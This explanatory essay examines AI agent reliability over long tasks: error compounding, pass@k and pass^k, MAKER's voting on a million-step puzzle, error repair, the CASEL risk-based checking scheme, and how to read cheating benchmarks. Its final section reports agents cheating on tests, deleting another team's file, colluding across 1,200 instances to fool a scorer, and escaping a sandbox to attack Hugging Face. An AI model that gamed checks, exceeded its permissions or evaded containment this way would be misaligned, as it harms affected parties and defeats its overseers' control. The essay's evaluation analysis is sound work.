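Much of this is because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much work it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Averaged over the models, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

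Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that end before the agent finishes even the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1% of short tasks to 25% of the longest. This shows that long tasks can be hard from the beginning, but not that early errors cause later ones. Their count of "meltdowns", runs in which the agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorganized, is more relevant to whether errors build on each other. Meltdowns made up as many as 19% of some models' runs. But the testers also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, so some failures on long tasks may come from that limit.

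Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning. They then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often a model got the next step wrong. Larger models still showed this effect, but letting models reason before answering largely removed it.

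An error that leads to more errors doesn't always lower the success rate, because a single uncorrected error may already be enough to fail the task. The later errors matter when the agent could otherwise have corrected the first one, or when harm grows with the number of errors. For example, an agent that pays one wrong invoice and then uses it as a model for the next 50 fails one task, just as it would have with only the first mistake, but it loses much more money.

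### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers report repeated runs in two ways with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If every run succeeds independently with probability p:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

**pass^k = p^k**

Pass@k suits work that is easy to check, such as a program with a good set of tests, because the user can keep the run that worked and discard the others. For an agent that does the same job every night without anyone checking the result, pass^k is more suitable.

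The average success rate alone determines neither of them. Both agents in this example succeed half the time:

| How success varies between tasks | One run | At least one of six | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds half the time | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| A third always succeed, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 66% | 34% |

GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks resembled the bottom row. Retrying helps such an agent less than the formula suggests, because it fails some tasks every time. But a task it has completed once is more likely to work again, so an operator can test each recurring job and hand over only the ones the agent keeps completing. Six tries are too few if failures would be serious, because an agent that succeeds at a job six times out of six could still fail up to 39% of the time, at 95% confidence.

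Older results show the same pattern. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of retail customer service in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs and completed 25% of tasks in all eight runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have completed 2% of tasks in all eight.

Khanal and colleagues ran each task three times and found that for the four best models, success varied more than twice as much between long tasks as between shorter ones, while for the weakest models it varied less between long tasks. They interpret high variation as a sign of capability. But most of this pattern follows from the success rates, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.2, and the measured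 ratio was 2.5. A buyer therefore learns little from this ratio that the success rates don't already show.

### Horizons on a company's own work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike much of the work inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do on the company's own research, and the results depend heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

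*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal results with horizons extrapolated from METR's trend. The extrapolation puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam derives the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a general index of capabilities, not from direct measurement, but METR's last direct measurements were also far above 12 minutes.

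An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is surprisingly low for agents that complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, that success rate implies an 80% horizon of 34 to 69 minutes. One explanation is that some tasks were impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. Suppose one task in six fails regardless of length, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file or the request makes no sense, and the hazard is constant for the rest. An agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks then has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

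In that case, no task is short enough for the agent to succeed 99% of the time, and better models would help less than better instructions. An operator can check whether this is the case by having people attempt a sample of the failed tasks.

### What human time leaves out of physical work

Robots also work through long sequences of steps, but a time horizon based on how long people take is a poor measure for most of their work. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could split it into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, a day's stowing in Amazon's warehouse is one short task done about 5,200 times. At 86% success per attempt, the robot is almost certain to fail at least once a day, but it doesn't need to avoid every failure because most waste only a few seconds. This work therefore calls for the harm formula rather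 than p^n.

Where one failure does end the task, the per-step reliability required depends on how many steps the task takes. An agent might make 20 tool calls in an hour of programming, so a 99% chance of completing the hour allows one error in about 2,000 calls. A humanoid takes 7,200 steps in an hour of continuous walking, so the same chance of completing the hour allows one fall in about 716,000 steps. The steps also aren't comparable, since one tool call may read a file and the next may rewrite a whole program.

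Physical work also has deadlines within the task. An agent on METR's tasks has an overall time limit but can stop to reconsider at any point, and Ord lists loose resource limits among the ways the tests differ from real use. Extra reasoning can make a software agent more reliable, but it can make a driving system less reliable because the car keeps moving while its software calculates.

Many physical mistakes, such as spilling hot coffee, can't be undone. Software mistakes are often easier to reverse, since a programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but some actions, such as sending money, can be just as permanent. A job the agent abandoned and a job it wrecked count as the same failure when measuring a horizon, so the horizon gives p in the harm formula but not the share of failures that are hazardous or their severity.

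How long a physical task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a robot. Ord notes that people can quickly do some spatial reasoning and intuitive physics tasks that AI systems can't do at all. A person can fold a napkin or turn a sock inside out in less than a minute. DYNA's robot folded napkins with 99.4% success, while Physical Intelligence's robots averaged 52% on a set of challenges that included turning a sock inside out.

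## How a million-step task was completed without an error

By the pⁿ formula, a system that gets 99% of its steps right has practically no chance of completing a million steps in a row. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed 1,048,575 steps without an error, using a small language model that made roughly one mistake per 1,000 steps. Their system, MAKER, runs the model several times on each step and moves on only when one answer has come up clearly more often than any other.

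The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to produce the whole sequence of moves themselves usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves. Beyond that, their success rate fell to zero.

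MAKER makes fresh calls to the model for every move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a fixed procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so earlier mistakes in the record can't mislead the model, as they did in the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues.

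Meyerson and colleagues chose the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for its cost. Reasoning models were not much more accurate on single moves, and the most expensive ones would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake. Each move needed at least three acceptable answers, so the run took at least 3.1 million answers. The shortest answer in the first round was 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which suggests the run used more than 800 million tokens.

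MAKER discards an answer and asks again if the answer is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, for example because a disk is missing from the new position. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, often because the model had started reasoning in circles. Answers that long were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such moves at most, but there were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting.

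### The voting arithmetic

An answer wins once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer now wins by the same margin. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so:

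**odds that the right answer wins = (p / (1 − p))^k to 1**

With 99% accuracy and a lead of three, the odds are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. Each additional vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer but adds only about one call per move:

| Required lead | Wrong moves per million | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically 0 | 1 |
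| 2 | 102 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 98.9% | 4.08 |

GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than this. At one mistake in 1,000 steps, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the task without an error, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues wanted at least a 95% chance, so they required a lead of three.

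The less accurate the model, the more votes each move needs. For a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of eight votes, which takes about ten votes per move, while a model that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 42, which takes about 210.

The method also depends on voting after every move. If the model wrote 1,000 moves at a time with 99% accuracy per move, only one answer in about 23,000 would be entirely correct, and MAKER would have to keep generating answers until several correct ones agreed.

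### What voting takes for granted

A single error-free run is consistent with any success rate above 5%, so the 99.9% figure depends on the formula's assumptions, which fit this puzzle unusually well.

The prompt contained the complete procedure for solving the puzzle, and a short program could follow it with almost no computing power. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, not whether they can devise one. In a smaller experiment, they had the model break up multiplication problems itself and vote on the breakdown. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers tested and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. This task was less scripted, but multiplication still has one right answer and well-known ways to break it up.

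The answers were also easy to compare because two correct answers contained exactly the same move and position, but two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though its mistakes then become another source of error. Voting can help a robot choose a movement, but the robot makes that movement only once, and its grip may still slip.

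Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is limited evidence of independence, because at one mistake in 1,000 the model would get only about ten moves wrong in each test. If none of ten errors is repeated, we can rule out only repeat rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

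One move in the main run, number 10,241, took 18 votes. Both published wrong answers mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and made an illegal move. They counted as different answers only because they put disk 13 in different places when writing out the new position. Otherwise, their votes would have counted together against the right answer. A simple program that checked whether moves were legal would have rejected both, and such a check is better than voting wherever the rules are precise enough to allow one.

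If the model is usually wrong on a step, voting makes things worse. Suppose it is right 99% of the time on every move except one, where it is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree:

| Required lead | Chance of getting the hard move right | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 8% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 2% |

The chance of completing the puzzle stays below one in five, whatever lead is required. The average accuracy over all the moves would still be 99.0%, so a test on a random sample would almost certainly miss the problem. Enough moderately hard moves can also make the run fail. If the model were right 80% of the time on 1,000 of the moves, a lead of four would leave about four errors, and the chance of a run without errors would be 2%.

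Changing the prompt's wording between votes might help if the wording is what confuses the model. Using models from several companies should also help, but less than it would if their errors were independent, because different models often give the same wrong answer.

### Detecting and undoing errors

An agent can also reach a low error rate by repairing its mistakes. If it detects and undoes a share r of its errors before they matter:

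**damaging error rate = raw error rate × (1 − r)**

Programmers can often make r high. They save a copy of the files, let the agent edit them, run tests and restore the copy if a test fails. How often they do this matters a great deal. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in a 1,000-step job, the tests catch every error, and restoring the copy undoes it completely:

| Test and save after every | Average number of steps to finish |
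|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 23 million |
| 100 steps | 2,730 |
| 10 steps | 1,110 |

The agent would repeat the whole job about 23,000 times before completing it without an error if it were tested only at the end. If it were tested after every 100 steps, it would repeat each 100-step block fewer than three times on average.

This doesn't work for a dropped glass. A robot may detect every glass it drops, but it can't repair them, so its r for glasses is zero. Its r for towels may be close to one, because it can pick up a dropped towel. To protect the glass, the robot has to detect the problem while it is still holding the glass, which is why some developers try to predict failures during a task.

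Software agents also take actions that they can't undo. Suppose an agent makes one error in 1,000 steps. 95% of its steps edit files, and it repairs 99% of its errors there. The other 5% send messages or money, and it can't repair any of those errors. Its rate of unrepaired errors is then 0.001 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05), or about one in 16,800 steps, and it completes 94% of 1,000-step jobs without one. Repairing every file error would raise this only to 95%, because messages and payments account for 84% of the unrepaired errors.

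Measured values of r, the share of errors that a machine detects and undoes, are hard to find. Amazon's stowing robot kept hold of the item in most of its failed attempts, and most of the long Waymo stops during San Francisco's power cut ended with the car driving on by itself, but neither result measures r.

For software agents, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 incidents that users reported online by severity. About 41% did no real damage, 38% caused a loss that users could recover from, 17% were costly to recover from, and 3% were irreversible or critical. These shares can't provide r either, because nobody has verified the reports, a language model assigned the ratings, and people are unlikely to post about a mistake that the agent quietly fixed. The collection also omits the number of runs without an incident, so it can't give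 a rate of misbehavior.

### Checking the actions that could do most harm

If some actions can't be undone, an agent should check those most carefully before acting. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides how much checking each call deserves. It estimates the probability that the call is wrong and the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then chooses the option with the lowest cost:

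**cost of an option = share of errors that remain × failure probability × consequence + cost of computing + cost of interrupting a person**

The first term is the harm formula applied to one call. The program can make the call immediately, verify it first, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask a person for approval, ask the user what they meant, or abstain. The available options depend on whether the action can be reversed. For example, a sandbox doesn't help with an irreversible bank transfer, and a search doesn't need approval.

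With cost settings from the experiment, three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong get different treatment. The consequences here are illustrative:

| Call | Consequence | Act at once | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | | |
| File edit | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | |
| Bank transfer | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.096 | | **0.061** |

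Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 20 repetitions of 6,000 tasks. Each task had 20 actions, of which 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A serious failure is a failed action with a consequence of at least 0.45. All the methods except the first two had the same computing budget:

| Method | Tasks with a serious failure | Average harm per task | Tasks with no failure at all | Actions sent to a person |
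|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Verify everything | 15.5% | 0.180 | 58.8% | 0% |
| Check the likeliest failures | 14.8% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the worst consequences | 4.4% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Check the highest probability × consequence | 5.8% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.5% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |

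CASEL halved serious failures compared with checking the most likely failures, though it completed slightly fewer tasks without any error. The simpler rule of ranking calls by probability times consequence did about as well, but CASEL interrupted people about 30% less often.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to matching the check to how reversible the action is, because serious failures more than doubled when CASEL was limited to verification. But that limit also removed the stronger checks. The simulation assumes that verification removes 58% of errors, a sandbox 85% and human approval 96%, so CASEL was bound to do worse with verification alone.

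Zhang and colleagues added a limit on total risk for each task and required extra checks once the agent reached it. Serious failures rose to 11.8% because the program used its checks on harmless actions late in the task.

Nobody has yet measured how well the checks work in practice. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed effectiveness of every check, CASEL's serious failures tripled to 21%. The assumed 96% effectiveness of human approval may be especially optimistic, since people who approve nearly two actions per task may stop reading them closely. The program never had the option to abstain in the simulation, and it could ask the user for clarification only in a separate test in which 10% of actions had unclear instructions. In that test, asking cut serious failures from 19.1% to 8.4%, assuming that an answer removes 95% of the errors that unclear instructions cause. Zhang and colleagues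 plan tests with real agents but haven't run them.

### Why a cheating rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use

CASEL needs a failure probability for each call, which users might try to take from published test results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A company that runs 10,000 GPT-6.2 Astra jobs a day might conclude that 80 of them involve cheating.

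That calculation treats the company's jobs as a random sample of Gray Swan's scenarios. Gray Swan calls the tasks "ordinary", but a task can look ordinary and still be in the test because it offers a way to cheat. In one example in Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a large file that another team was using. Most jobs don't offer such an opportunity. A better estimate needs another factor:

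**runs with cheating = runs × share of runs that offer a usable shortcut × cheating rate when there is one**

If one job in 100 offers a shortcut like those in the scenarios, the company should expect 0.8 cases a day instead of 80. If its jobs have many tests that an agent can easily cheat, there could be more than 80. The tracker provides only the last factor, and even that is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, for which Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

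*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This makes the measured cheating rate more accurate, but because the shortcuts are planted, the test can't show how often they occur in normal work.

The rate can also change completely with the wording of the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its own ability at chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 runs. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used the program in none of five runs. Five runs are too few to show that the problem has gone, but the drop is much too large to be chance, and it suggests that some of the original "cheating" was a misunderstanding.

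Even the same runs can give very different cheating rates, depending on the denominator. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. Only 41.5% of runs passed, so cheated passes were about 15% of all runs. Earlier audits of similar tasks found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Strict instructions reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

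Undetected cheating biases the estimates in the other direction. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records. It treats the results as lower bounds on the amount of cheating because the model may miss some cases.

A company can avoid most of these problems by checking a random sample of its own runs. If reviewers read 300 of them and find no cheating, the rule of three puts the rate below 1%, provided they would have noticed any. At 10,000 runs a day, that could still mean up to 100 cases a day, so the company also needs to know what cheating would damage. The cases also may not be independent. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool its scoring program. Agents in the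 test also escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.
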